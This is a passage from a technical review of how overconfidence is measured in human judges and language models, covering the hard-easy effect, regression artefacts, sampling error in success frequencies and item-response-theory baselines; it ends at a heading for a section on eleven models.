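Brenner and colleagues thought that a verdict that changes with the direction of analysis shows only that the slope is the wrong index, so they relied on the mean gap instead. They also answered Gigerenzer's more basic objection that comparing average confidence with a percentage of correct answers is comparing "apples and oranges", because a probability for a single event is not a frequency. They replied that experimenters tell participants, for example, that 70% of the statements to which they assign 70% should turn out to be true. Some experimenters also paid participants by that rule. A client whose lawyer expresses 99% confidence in a prediction can fairly complain on learning that such predictions come true only 75% of the time.

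These instructions ask for calibration in the usual direction. Even a calibrated reporter can show conservatism in the reversed plot, so conservatism there does not alone mean that someone failed to follow the instructions.

To test Gigerenzer's objection, they needed a task that let people use the same evidence to state either a confidence or a frequency. They gave a personality inventory to 206 Stanford undergraduates, who rated themselves as extrovert or introvert, analytic or intuitive, and adaptive or decisive. These students also answered 50 questions about their habits and preferences, such as whether they were often late for class, and chose between 28 pairs of occupations. Another 39 students saw a personality profile and predicted the answers. Half predicted what one randomly chosen person with that profile had said, and gave their confidence. The other half predicted the majority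 answer among everyone with that profile, and estimated the size of the majority.

Asking for frequencies did not make overconfidence go away. The two groups gave almost the same numbers. Average confidence across all items was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, a gap of 12.5 points. In a repeat at Tel Aviv University, with 86 participants and $20 prizes for the five most accurate, average confidence was 76.9% and accuracy was 56.7%.

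Each question about majorities had a true frequency as well as an average estimate, so the data could also be plotted in both directions. For the introvert, analytic and decisive profile, the correlation between the two was only 0.22, so the regression lines had very different slopes. But the lines crossed where the average estimate was 72% and the average true frequency was 56%, and the estimate was too high on 87% of the items. Because the estimates were so far above the true frequencies on average, both plots show overconfidence over most of the range.

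The experiment also points to a source of error that, unlike noise, would remain if the participants were asked again. They seem to have predicted the answers that looked typical of each profile. A separate group of students judged which answer was more typical, and the predictions correlated with those judgments at 0.96 for one profile and 0.89 for the other, but with the real answers at only 0.48 and 0.55. Other students, who saw no profile, estimated how common each answer was among their peers, and their estimates correlated with the real answers at 0.61 and 0.75. The participants would therefore have done better to ignore the profile and rely on what they knew about students in general.

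Part of the disagreement may come from the shift in the meaning of "overconfidence" that Harvey (1997) criticised in *Confidence in judgment*. The cognitive psychologists were mostly concerned with the mean gap between confidence and accuracy, while the regression argument is mostly about overextremity, so both sides could be right.

### Three artefacts behind the hard-easy effect

The *hard-easy effect* is overconfidence on hard sets of questions and underconfidence on easy ones. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people shifted from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75% correct. Many psychologists came to regard the effect as the main finding of calibration research. Brenner and colleagues thought it hardly surprising. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so it should fall as accuracy rises on statistical grounds alone.

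Across a set of tests, the hard-easy effect is the slope of the line that predicts the mean gap (average confidence minus accuracy) from accuracy. This slope equals the slope of confidence on accuracy, minus one, so the effect appears whenever the slope of confidence on accuracy is below 1. The hard-easy effect is therefore the reversed reading, confidence given accuracy, applied to whole tests instead of single questions.

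Juslin and colleagues identified three artefacts that can each produce such a slope. One is the *scale-end effect*. When people choose between two answers, the confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so those who are only guessing, with accuracy of about 50%, cannot be underconfident, and those who are always right cannot be overconfident. Noise makes this worse, because errors at either end of the scale can only go inward. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of this noise to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. According to the model, noise alone would produce six points of overconfidence on a test with 50% accuracy and six points of underconfidence on one with 100% accuracy.

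This weakens the claim that the mean gap identifies overconfidence without a model of error. At the Stanford students' accuracy of about 60%, the fitted model predicts that noise alone would produce roughly four points of overconfidence. The observed gap was 12.5 points, so as a rough estimate, about eight points would remain if the students answered as noisily as the people in Juslin's laboratory.

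The second artefact, *linear dependency*, can occur without noise in confidence. Juslin and colleagues illustrate it with four invented units, which could be people or topics.

| Unit | True accuracy | Average confidence | Chance error in measured accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | +5 points | 80% | −5 points |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | −5 points | 70% | +5 points |
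| 3 | 75% | 75% | +5 points | 80% | −5 points |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | −5 points | 70% | +5 points |

Average confidence equals true accuracy in every row, yet the correlation between measured accuracy and the apparent gap is −1. The gap is average confidence minus measured accuracy, so measured accuracy is part of both quantities being correlated. Good luck in the marks therefore makes a unit look both better informed than it is and underconfident. Measured accuracy also usually has a larger error than average confidence, partly because it depends heavily on which questions the experimenter happened to choose.

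Merkle proves in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that nearly everyone should show the hard-easy effect. He assumes that every test draws its questions from the same distribution of difficulty, and that people's true judgments are perfectly calibrated but they add noise when they state a number. The effect then appears whenever the variance of that noise is less than the average of $t(1-t)$, where $t$ is the true chance of a correct answer. This average is 0.167 if the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and 0.145 in a mix adapted from Erev and colleagues, in which 30% of the questions are pure guesses and another 30% are certainties. Estimates of the noise variance in people are far lower, between 0.015 and 0.03. The effect appears both in someone who states the exact chance on every question and in someone whose stated confidence is unrelated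 to the questions.

Merkle concludes that the effect says nothing about how good a judge is. That is true of its presence, but its size can still be informative. Suppose the average true chance differs from test to test with a standard deviation of ten points, and someone states the exact chance on every question. Luck in the marks adds a variance of about $0.167/n$ to measured accuracy on a test of $n$ questions, so the hard-easy slope is

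$$-\frac{0.167/n}{0.01+0.167/n}.$$

The slope is about −0.63 with ten questions per test and about −0.14 with 100. A slope of −0.6 on long tests would need another explanation.

The remaining artefact is *regression*. Juslin and colleagues call the part due to measurement error *measurement regression* and the part due to a stable mismatch *population regression*. If someone's true average confidence is 75% on each of two topics, but their true accuracy is 65% on one and 85% on the other, the mismatch will appear every time they are tested. Juslin and colleagues accept that population regression is a more genuine hard-easy effect, but doubt that biased thinking explains it. One popular theory holds that people search their memory for reasons to support the answer they have chosen. To explain underconfidence on easy questions, the theory would have to say that people start searching for reasons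 against their answer once accuracy passes 75%.

They then corrected 17 data sets from their own laboratory for scale-end effects and linear dependency. For linear dependency, they used a method from Klayman and colleagues. They split each set of questions in two, measured accuracy on one half and the mean gap on the other, and then swapped the halves. This kept the same lucky answers from affecting both quantities.

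| Correction | Slope of mean gap on accuracy | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | 51% |
| Scale-end effects | −0.41 | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 | 6% |

After both corrections, the fitted line showed three points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and six points of underconfidence at 100%. The remaining slope was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.07, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one about three-quarters the size of the original. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined. They did not correct for population regression, which may account for some of the remaining slope.

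They also analysed a much larger collection, 130 samples from many laboratories, in the other direction. The mean gap fell steeply as tests got easier when they plotted it against accuracy, but had no slope reliably different from zero when they plotted it against average confidence. The hard-easy effect therefore disappeared when they changed the direction of analysis. Average overconfidence remained in the 95 samples for which researchers had not drawn the questions at random from a defined domain. In those samples, people were about nine points too confident whether their average confidence was high or low.

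### Whether trick questions cause overconfidence

The gap was close to zero in the other 35 samples, which used randomly drawn questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) began a separate dispute over this difference. It proposed that people who don't know an answer infer it from clues, and that their confidence reflects how well each clue works in ordinary life. Asked whether Rome or New York is further north, someone might reason that the warmer city is probably further south. That rule usually works, but it gives the wrong answer here. Surprising facts make attractive quiz questions, so a quiz may contain far more of these exceptions than ordinary life does. People then look overconfident on the quiz even though their confidence matches how well the clues work in ordinary life.

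The theory predicted that overconfidence would vanish if researchers drew questions at random from a natural domain, such as all pairs of large German cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues found overconfidence on ordinary general-knowledge questions, where accuracy was 53%, but not on questions about cities, where it was 72%. Griffin and Tversky pointed out that the city questions were much easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole result.

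Brenner and colleagues collected evidence against the theory. Griffin and Tversky had drawn pairs of American states at random and asked people which had the larger population. Average confidence was 75% and accuracy 68%. Among some 25 data sets with randomly drawn questions, all five with an accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, averaging seven points, and all four with an accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, averaging five points. Researchers had also found overconfidence where no one had selected any questions, for example in doctors' predictions of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession. Brenner and colleagues also doubted that anyone could define the population of "general knowledge" questions. They knew of no evidence that random selection reduced overconfidence except by changing how difficult the questions were.

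In the review by Juslin and colleagues, average confidence was 73% for both the selected and the randomly drawn questions, as the theory predicts, but accuracy was 64% for the selected questions and 72% for the randomly drawn ones. To control for difficulty, Juslin and colleagues also compared hard samples of each kind that were matched for accuracy, which averaged 65%. In these matched samples, overconfidence was ten points on the selected questions and five on the randomly drawn ones.

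This is fairly good evidence that selection matters, although the studies differed in many other ways. But five points of overconfidence remained on hard questions that nobody had picked for their trickiness, so selection isn't the only cause. Noise at the ends of the scale would account for about half of that, judging by the model fitted to the laboratory data. The strong form of the theory, in which random selection removes overconfidence whatever the difficulty, looks wrong, but the evidence is consistent with a weaker form in which random selection only reduces it.

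Juslin and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If overconfidence reflects a bias in thinking, it should appear at most levels of accuracy, including above 75%, where the artefacts work against it. They found no study with randomly drawn questions and accuracy above 75% that showed significant overconfidence. They argued that studies using only hard questions cannot settle the matter, because studies using only easy ones could equally "prove" that people are underconfident. But their review covers only general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, so it cannot rule out a bias in predictions about people, such as those made in the Stanford experiment.

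### When miscalibration is evidence of irrationality

Psychologists on both sides tended to assume that a rational person would be well calibrated. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asks when that is true. If someone gives 80% confidence to each of a group of answers, calling them irrationally overconfident means claiming that their evidence supports less than 80% confidence on average. A calibration study measures only the share of those answers that are correct, so inferring irrationality from it requires a reason to expect that share to be close to the average confidence the evidence supports.

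Dorst gives two conditions under which it should be. *Deference* requires that if you learned the person's evidence supported an average confidence of, say, 70% in those answers, you would be 70% confident in each of them. *Independence* requires that, once you know that average, learning whether some of the answers were right would not change your view of the others.

When both conditions hold, the usual inference works well. Suppose someone gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, and you initially think their evidence is equally likely to support any average confidence from 60% to 99%. You then learn that 70% were right. The probability that the evidence supported an average below 75%, which Dorst counts as substantial overconfidence, rises from 37.5% to 78%.

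Independence can fail for a rational person. Dorst imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. You draw one coin and toss it ten times. Before the first toss, your rational confidence in heads is 60% for each toss, but the share of heads will be either 0% or 100%, so you are certain to be miscalibrated.

Researchers should not defer to a participant's confidence when they know something the participant did not. They nearly always do, because they know the score on the whole test. If that score is surprisingly low, they should expect even a rational participant's 80% answers to be right less than 80% of the time. Dorst reworks the example with information that lowers the expected accuracy of those answers by ten percentage points. The same result, 70% correct, now reduces the probability of substantial overconfidence from 37.5% to 22%.

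He also simulated a judge who knows the exact bias of every coin and predicts how each will land, with biases spread evenly from 50% to 100%. The judge's average confidence was 72.7% on simulated tests where it got 60% right, and 77% on tests where it got 90% right. The luck in test scores that Juslin and Merkle describe therefore creates a hard-easy effect even when the judge's confidence matches each coin's true bias.

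To compare with real people, Dorst asked 200 US residents which of two cities had the larger population, using random pairs from the country's 20 most populous cities. Their average confidence was 79.8% and their accuracy was 68.0%. He then split the questions by how many people had answered them correctly.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% | +11.8 points |
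| Hard (under 75% correct) | 75.1% | 45.2% | +29.9 points |
| Easy (over 75% correct) | 84.7% | 92.1% | −7.4 points |

The calibration curves of these participants were flatter than those of the simulated perfect judge. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 30 points to the simulated judge brought its curves close to theirs. But the noisy simulation almost never produced scores as low as those on the hard questions. Only 183 of eight million simulated tests had an accuracy of 51.5% or less. Dorst suspected that the questions were not independent, since someone with a mistaken picture of which cities are large will get many pairs wrong. When he let the evidence vary in how misleading it was, the simulation fitted well with half as much noise.

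He acknowledges that he chose that last model after seeing the data. It shows that people who respond sensibly to uneven evidence could produce curves like these, but not that his participants did, because no one measured how misleading their evidence was. The overall gap is also hard to reconcile with the strong form of the selection theory, since he drew the pairs at random.

Dorst's argument is about whether people are to blame for their overconfidence, and it does not solve the practical problem. He accepts that calibration scores are an excellent guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were and to how they might do better. Anyone who relies on a confident but wrong answer loses just as much when the confidence came from good reasoning about misleading evidence as when it came from bad reasoning.

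### Kinds of overconfidence

People can also be overconfident by one measure and underconfident by another when both measures are mean gaps and no answers are grouped. Brenner and colleagues describe a study by May of students' knowledge of psychology, in which the students answered 72% of the questions correctly. Their average confidence in individual answers was 81%, nine points too high, but their average estimate of the percentage they had got right was 63%, nine points too low. Brenner and colleagues think this is probably because people base their confidence in an answer on the arguments for and against it, but base an estimate of their score more on how hard the test seemed.

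Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence that help explain such results: overestimating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and being too certain of one's beliefs, which they call *overprecision*. They found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their performance but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks the reverse is true. Overprecision was the most persistent of the three.

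Researchers often test for overprecision by asking people for a range that is 90% likely to contain some quantity, such as the length of the Amazon. The true value falls outside as many as half of these ranges. Dorst is not sure that even this shows irrationality. Someone who gives a 90% range is 95% confident that the value is above the lower end and 95% confident that it is below the upper end. In his simulations of hard tests, at most 75% of such 95% judgments are true. If each end fails a quarter of the time, the true value falls outside half of the ranges, because it can't be both below the lower end and above the upper end. Juslin and colleagues likewise attribute most of the extra overconfidence in ranges to the way noise interacts with the range format, with a modest additional bias toward the person's first guess.

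*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* tests for overconfidence without asking for probabilities or ranges. Participants estimated an uncertain quantity when guessing too high and guessing too low were penalised differently. If guessing too high is penalised more, people should lower their estimates, and they should lower them further the less they know. Participants adjusted less than their actual knowledge warranted, as though they were surer than they had reason to be. Because nobody stated a confidence, neither the ends of a probability scale nor the choice between grouping by confidence and grouping by accuracy could have produced this result.

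## What counts as the true chance of being correct

In the poker-chip experiments, psychologists could calculate the right probability for every trial. Nobody can do that for most questions put to a language model, so grouping those questions by their true chance of success requires a substitute for it. The four candidates are the single outcome (right or wrong), the model's success frequency over repeated attempts, a probability calculated from outside data, and an estimate of the question's difficulty. The same stated confidence can look too high against one of these and too low against another.

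### The single outcome

Sorting confidence by whether each answer was right needs no extra data, since every test already records this, but it makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on every question and always states 80%. Its confidence then appears 20 points too low on correct answers and 80 points too high on wrong ones. To avoid both apparent errors, the model would have to state 100% whenever it was right and 0% whenever it was wrong.

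For a reporter who is calibrated in the usual reading, an answer stated at confidence $C$ is right with probability $C$. High values therefore turn up more often among the correct answers, and the two averages are

$$E[C\mid \text{correct}]=\frac{E[C^2]}{E[C]}=\mu_C+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\mu_C},\qquad E[C\mid \text{wrong}]=\mu_C-\frac{\sigma_C^2}{1-\mu_C}.$$

The exact model from the first section, whose confidence is 90% on half its questions and 60% on the other half, has an average confidence of 78% on its correct answers and 66% on its wrong ones. A researcher would need to compare another model's confidence on wrong answers with a baseline like this 66%.

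Current studies often leave the baseline out. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), a study of models that rate search results, scores overconfidence only on wrong answers and underconfidence only on correct ones. If the overconfidence score is one minus the average confidence on wrong answers, a perfectly calibrated model that always reports 80% confidence gets 0.2 out of 1. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measure the share of all answers that are wrong and stated with confidence above a high threshold. With a threshold of 80%, that share would be 5% for the exact model in the opening example and 8% for the mixed model, and only the extra three percentage points would come from miscalibration.

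In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), average confidence on wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90 on a rating scale when judges received fuller explanations. The paper calls this "the definition of overconfidence", yet confidence tracked accuracy better with the full explanations than without them.

Selecting questions by outcome can also mislead when it uses two models' answers. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether confidence follows changes in what a model knows. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, they compare checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) on questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and the other gets wrong.

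Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and each states 80% confidence. The first is right and the second wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions, and the reverse happens on another 16%. Within this 32%, each checkpoint is right half the time, so its 80% confidence looks 30 points too high, even though it matches the checkpoint's accuracy over the whole test.

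Wang and colleagues correct for the selection by adjusting the two confidences, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The first becomes

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)},$$

which is the probability that the first checkpoint is the correct one, given that exactly one is. Two confidences of 80% both become 50%, while 90% and 60% become 86% and 14%. The formula assumes independence, and a later checkpoint usually inherits answers from an earlier one. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less on questions where the two give different answers, and a correction that they fitted to data produced similar results.

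### Success frequency

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times because it starts afresh with each request, whereas a person would usually remember their first answer. They keep the model, the wording and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word) fixed, grade each answer, and calculate the share that are correct. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) treat this share as an estimate of a *success probability*, which they define for one fixed way of producing answers.

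The idea goes back at least to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They drew 30 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and called the share that were correct the "ground truth" for whether the model knew the answer. If 20 of the 30 were correct, they trained the model on 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't know". A model trained this way on trivia was well calibrated when predicting its success on new trivia questions. On other kinds of task its calibration was often poor, mostly because its predictions were too low.

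*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) used how often a model answered each question correctly to train it to state its confidence in words. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Cacioli set the target confidence at 5% for questions the model never answered correctly, 15% for those it answered correctly once, and so on up to 95% for ten out of ten. Each training example paired the model's most frequent answer to a question with the target for that question.

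Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the questions on which the most frequent answer was correct. Training on these 1,107 questions lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 points, and the preregistered rules required stopping after this result. Selection by outcome also caused this failure. The filter had removed the questions that the model usually got wrong, and with them almost every example of low confidence, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question.

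In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with randomly shuffled targets gave 0.501, so the improvement came from information in the targets. But after training on the real targets, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. On 1,000 new questions, the 498 answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and the 494 at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy were both about 50%, so the mean gap between them was close to zero even though both stated values were much too extreme.

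The training data explain the two values. The model had answered 963 questions correctly all ten times and 729 incorrectly all ten times, leaving only 308 (15%) in between. For this model at this temperature, success frequency was therefore almost the same as the outcome of a single attempt, and grouping by it would tell us little about questions of medium difficulty.

### Sampling error in success frequency

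When the true success rate is $p$, the share of $n$ independent answers that are correct has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With a true rate of 0.8 and ten answers, this is about 0.13. The model will get all ten answers right on roughly one such question in nine, and six or fewer right on roughly one in eight.

This error creates a new regression effect. Some of the questions that score ten out of ten have been lucky, so their true rates average less than 100%, and a model that states the true rate will look underconfident on them. At the bottom of the scale, the same model will look overconfident. Even for a reporter who states the exact chance every time, the slope of the reversed plot falls from 1 to

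$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(P)}{\operatorname{Var}(P)+E[P(1-P)]/n}.$$

For a test on which half the questions have a true chance of 90% and half have 60%, the formula gives these slopes:

| Answers per question | Standard deviation at a true rate of 80% | Slope for a reporter who states the exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 0.12 |
| 10 | 12.6 points | 0.58 |
| 30 | 7.3 points | 0.80 |
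| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.93 |

With one answer per question, the frequency is that answer's outcome, and the slope of 0.12 is the 12-point difference between the exact model's 78% and 66%. Even with ten answers per question, a researcher who ignored sampling error would report that the model's confidence was pulled strongly toward the middle, although its confidence was exactly right.

The same noise does much less harm in training. Li and colleagues also use ten answers per question and accept that more would make their targets more precise. But they show that their training loss, averaged over the random variation in those answers, is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals the true success probability. The sampling errors cancel out on average as long as the questions aren't sorted by score.

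One remedy is to sort the questions by their score on five of the ten answers and measure each group's accuracy on the other five. The luck that put a question in the top group does not carry over to the other five, so their score is an unbiased measure of how often the model succeeds on that group. If the model states its exact chance of being correct on each question, its average confidence in a group will match this score, apart from random variation. The confidence should also come from separate requests, so that it cannot reflect the luck of a particular answer.

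The split also shows how reliable the scores are. In the 90% and 60% example, scores on the two halves correlate at 0.41. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, converts this into a reliability of 0.58 for the full ten answers. Dividing the observed slope of 0.58 by that reliability brings it back to 1.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this check to the change in a model's success rate when irrelevant text accompanies a question. With 20 answers in each condition, the correlation between halves averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, but only 0.50 on HLE, a set of very hard academic questions. The formula turns these averages into reliabilities of about 0.84 and 0.67. A difference between two rates is noisier than a single rate, so a plain success frequency would probably be more reliable, but 20 samples clearly do not eliminate the noise.

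Another remedy is to model how the true rates vary across questions. The *beta-binomial* model assumes that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. If a question has $u$ correct answers out of $m$, the best estimate of its true rate is

$$E[P\mid u]=\frac{a+u}{a+b+m}.$$

This pulls each score toward the average for the whole set, more strongly when there are fewer samples. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits $a$ and $b$ for each model across 57 mathematics problems by maximum likelihood. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the counts directly, which allows the number of attempts to vary by question, and finds that this better predicts the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

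For the 90% and 60% questions, a beta distribution with the same average and spread has $a=5.5$ and $b=1.83$. This corrects a score of ten out of ten to 89% and five out of ten to 61%, which is sensible given the real rates. The size of the correction depends heavily on the test. In Cacioli's data, where most questions scored zero or ten, a rough fit gives $a=0.07$ and $b=0.06$, and ten out of ten becomes 99%. Cacioli's 95% target for questions that scored ten was therefore probably too low, though it would have been too high for the 90% and 60% questions.

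*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same model to derive the share of the variation in single marks that comes from real differences between questions, which is $1/(a+b+1)$. This share is 0.12 for the 90% and 60% questions, the same as the slope for one answer per question, and about 0.88 for the rough fit to Cacioli's data. A researcher could estimate it in a pilot study before deciding how many answers to collect.

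### A probability from outside the model

For some questions, the outcome is uncertain but someone has already measured its probability. An actuarial table gives the chance that a person of a certain age and sex will die within a given range of years, and Michael and colleagues use such tables to test models' confidence in predictions of lifespan. With a table, there is no need to estimate the true chance by asking the model many times, which would introduce sampling error. The question also supplies the facts about the person on which the probability depends. If a model's average confidence at a given true chance differs from that chance, a missing fact about the person can't be the reason, but the model may not know the table.

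But the probability is "true" only relative to that information. If the question also included the fact that the person smoked, the right answer would change. And a life table doesn't give the probability that a model can name a capital city or complete a proof.

For questions with no single right answer, *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of people who give each answer as the true chance. This share also comes from outside the model, but it is the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person. If 70% of people share a misconception, a model that repeats it has a 70% chance of agreement and no chance of being correct.

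### Group averages and item response theory

Researchers can also sort questions into groups by topic, by exam, or by how many other models answer them correctly, and compare average confidence with average accuracy in each group. In a large group, the luck in individual marks mostly cancels out, but the averages can hide errors in confidence on individual questions. For example, a group with 75% accuracy might be an even mix of questions that the model has a 90% chance and a 60% chance of answering correctly. If the model stated 60% confidence on the first kind and 90% on the second, its average confidence would still match the group's accuracy. Researchers must also sort the questions by something other than the marks being analysed, or they will reintroduce the linear dependency that Juslin and colleagues found in human studies.

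*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates a separate probability for every model and question from a single table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and when ability is one unit lower, it is 27%. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of marks most probable. A model that got a question wrong may therefore still have a high estimated chance of answering it correctly, if it did well overall and most other models got that question right.

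Two common extensions, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out, add features of the question. One is how sharply success rises with ability. The other is a minimum chance $c_j$ for lucky guesses:

$$P=c_j+(1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

On a question with four options, $c_j$ might be 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty would succeed 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The "true" chance therefore depends partly on the formula. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats safe responses as correct ones, found that the sharpness $a_j$ varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. The Rasch model assumes that $a_j$ is constant, which held for none of them.

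Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, judge confidence against Rasch probabilities. They gave 100 medical questions to 20 models under five prompt styles, treated each pairing of model and prompt style as a separate test-taker, and estimated its chance of error on each question. They then showed each model its earlier answer, asked how likely that answer was to be wrong, and compared the model's reply with the Rasch estimate using cross-entropy, a penalty that is smaller when the two agree. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar abilities (1.68 and 1.45), but their penalties were 1.06 and 4.13.

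This shows that models of similar ability can differ greatly in how they judge their own answers, but not that Gemini's judgments were worse guides to which answers were right. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which is meant to give the same answer every time, but the Rasch estimate might still be 60% on a question that a model always gets right. A model that could perfectly identify its correct answers would state error probabilities of 0% for those and 100% for the rest, and the formula would give it an infinite penalty.

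Chen and colleagues also tried telling the models how difficult each question was, using the average Rasch chance of error across all models. Gemini's penalty fell to 1.59. But the hint and the standard come from the same fitted Rasch model, so some of the improvement may come from giving the models part of the information used to score them.

Another weakness of a Rasch model is that it must rank questions in the same order of difficulty for every language model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and questions on a shared map, where a model is more likely to answer a question correctly if the two are closer together. The difficulty of a question for people is an even less certain guide to a model's chance of being correct. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*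 (2025) found mostly weak links between the probability that models gave to the right answer and the success rate expected of human test-takers. On some sets of questions, the relationship was reversed.

Much of what confidence reflects is still how difficult a question is for models in general. Wang and colleagues took an early checkpoint's confidence on each question and reused it for later checkpoints. The AUROC was still above 0.8 on the full tests, but exactly 0.5 on questions where only one of two later checkpoints was right, because both had the same reused number. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern with two models trained on different data. On the 650 questions that only the first model got right, its average predicted success was 46% and the second model's was 41%. That five-point difference is the part of confidence specific to each model, and a standard based on general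 difficulty would miss it.

### One answer or many

Success frequency seems the most natural standard for a model, but it has a conceptual problem that more samples cannot fix. A user receives one answer, which is either right or wrong if the question is factual, whereas a 60% success frequency describes the question and how the researchers sampled answers to it.

Suppose a model asked to name the third US president answers Thomas Jefferson 60% of the time and James Monroe 40% of the time. The right confidence is 60% before it answers, but once it has answered "Monroe", a model that could recognise its mistake should state a confidence close to zero. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses the second meaning of confidence, the probability that the particular answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues measured the two separately, by training a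 model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and by asking it whether a proposed answer was true.

Researchers could collect a confidence with each of the ten answers and average them. A model that gave 100% to its six correct answers and 0% to its four wrong ones would then average 60%, as would a model that gave 60% every time. The reversed plot would put both on the diagonal, though only the first model's confidences would show a user which answers to reject. If researchers instead collected a single confidence per question, the first model would land at 0% or 100%, far from the diagonal, even though its confidence would be the better guide to whether an answer is correct.

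A model can also answer correctly often for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues repeat an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked for a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100. Picking at random would give a correct answer about three-quarters of the time, and it requires no knowledge of what "composite" means.

The frequency also changes with the conditions:

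- **Temperature.** Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time at a temperature of 0. A stated 85% is then 15 points too high by the first standard and 15 points too low by the second.
- **Length limits.** *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) estimates a separate success probability for each limit on how much text a model may produce, since a model that runs out of room may never reach its answer.
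- **Evidence.** Li and colleagues describe a newborn with a bowel disorder. One model made the right diagnosis in two of ten attempts from the medical history alone, in four of ten after also seeing an X-ray, and in all ten after a biopsy result as well.

There is therefore no single "true chance", and a reversed reading has no definite meaning unless researchers state which standard they chose and under what conditions they measured it. The choice affects the mean gap much less. Under fixed conditions, single outcomes, success frequencies and group accuracies all average to the overall accuracy, and so do Rasch probabilities if the model's ability is estimated by maximum likelihood. Switching between these standards therefore changes the mean gap only by sampling error, but it can change the slope of the reversed plot from 0.12 to 1 for a model that has reported its chances perfectly.

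## Which findings about language models survive

A finding of overconfidence survives here only if average confidence exceeds accuracy over the whole set of questions, and still does when we group the questions by difficulty or by the true chance of a correct answer. Most studies publish enough data to check only the first condition, but the mean gap between confidence and accuracy limits the possible results for the second.

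Let $\beta$ be the slope of the reversed plot. If the plot is roughly straight and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, it crosses the diagonal at a true chance of

$$P^*=\mu_C+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,(\mu_C-\mu_P).$$

When a model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy, the plot crosses the diagonal at or above average confidence. If a model has 60% accuracy and 90% average confidence, its confidence is too high, on average, wherever its true chance of being correct is below 90%. If its average confidence were also 60%, the plot would cross the diagonal at 60%, and its confidence would be too high only on questions harder than average.

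Because noise pulls average confidence toward the middle of the scale, it can create some mean gap of its own, but only up to a point. On a scale from 0% to 100%, with a correct judgment underneath, average confidence on a question therefore cannot exceed its true chance or 50%, whichever is higher. Neither is ever above $(1+P)/2$, so over a whole test with accuracy $a$,

$$\mu_C\le\frac{1+a}{2}.$$

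Noise alone can produce a mean gap between confidence and accuracy of at most half the error rate, so a larger gap needs another explanation. Real noise would rarely produce a gap close to this limit, so a smaller one may need another explanation too.

### Eleven models on six question sets

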